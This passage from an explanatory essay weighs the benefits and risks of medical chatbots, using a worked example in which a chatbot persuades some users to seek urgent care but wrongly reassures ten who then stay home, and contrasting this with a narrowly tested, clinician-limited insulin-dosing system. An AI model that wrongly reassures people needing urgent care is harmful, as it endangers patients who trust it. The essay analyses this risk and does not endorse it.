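The alternative also varies from person to person. Someone with no doctor nearby may have only a search engine or a relative to ask, so a chatbot that is worse than a doctor could still help her. Someone who can see a doctor today loses a lot if the chatbot persuades her to stay at home. Rajiva Gupta, a physician writing in Hindustan Times, argues that India must avoid a system in which people who cannot afford a doctor get only AI. Those people could still use a chatbot now, but his worry is a reason not to count it as a replacement for the missing doctors.

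When a chatbot advises people to seek care, the risks are different from when it advises them not to. Suppose 100 of its users need urgent care, and 60 of them would have sought it anyway. The chatbot persuades 30 of the other 40 to go, but wrongly reassures 10 of the 60, who stay at home. As a result, 80 people get care instead of 60, so the chatbot does good on balance, but 10 people are worse off because they trusted it. If it never discouraged people who already planned to seek care, 90 would go. There would also be more needless visits, and a health service would have to decide how many of those are as bad as one missed emergency.

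A chatbot could take on more responsibility for a narrow task that someone has tested separately. Developers can test whether UpDoc, the insulin-dosing system, improves patients' blood sugar, and clinicians can change the limits they set for it or stop using it. A good record at adjusting insulin would not show that the same language model can safely tell someone to ignore chest pain.
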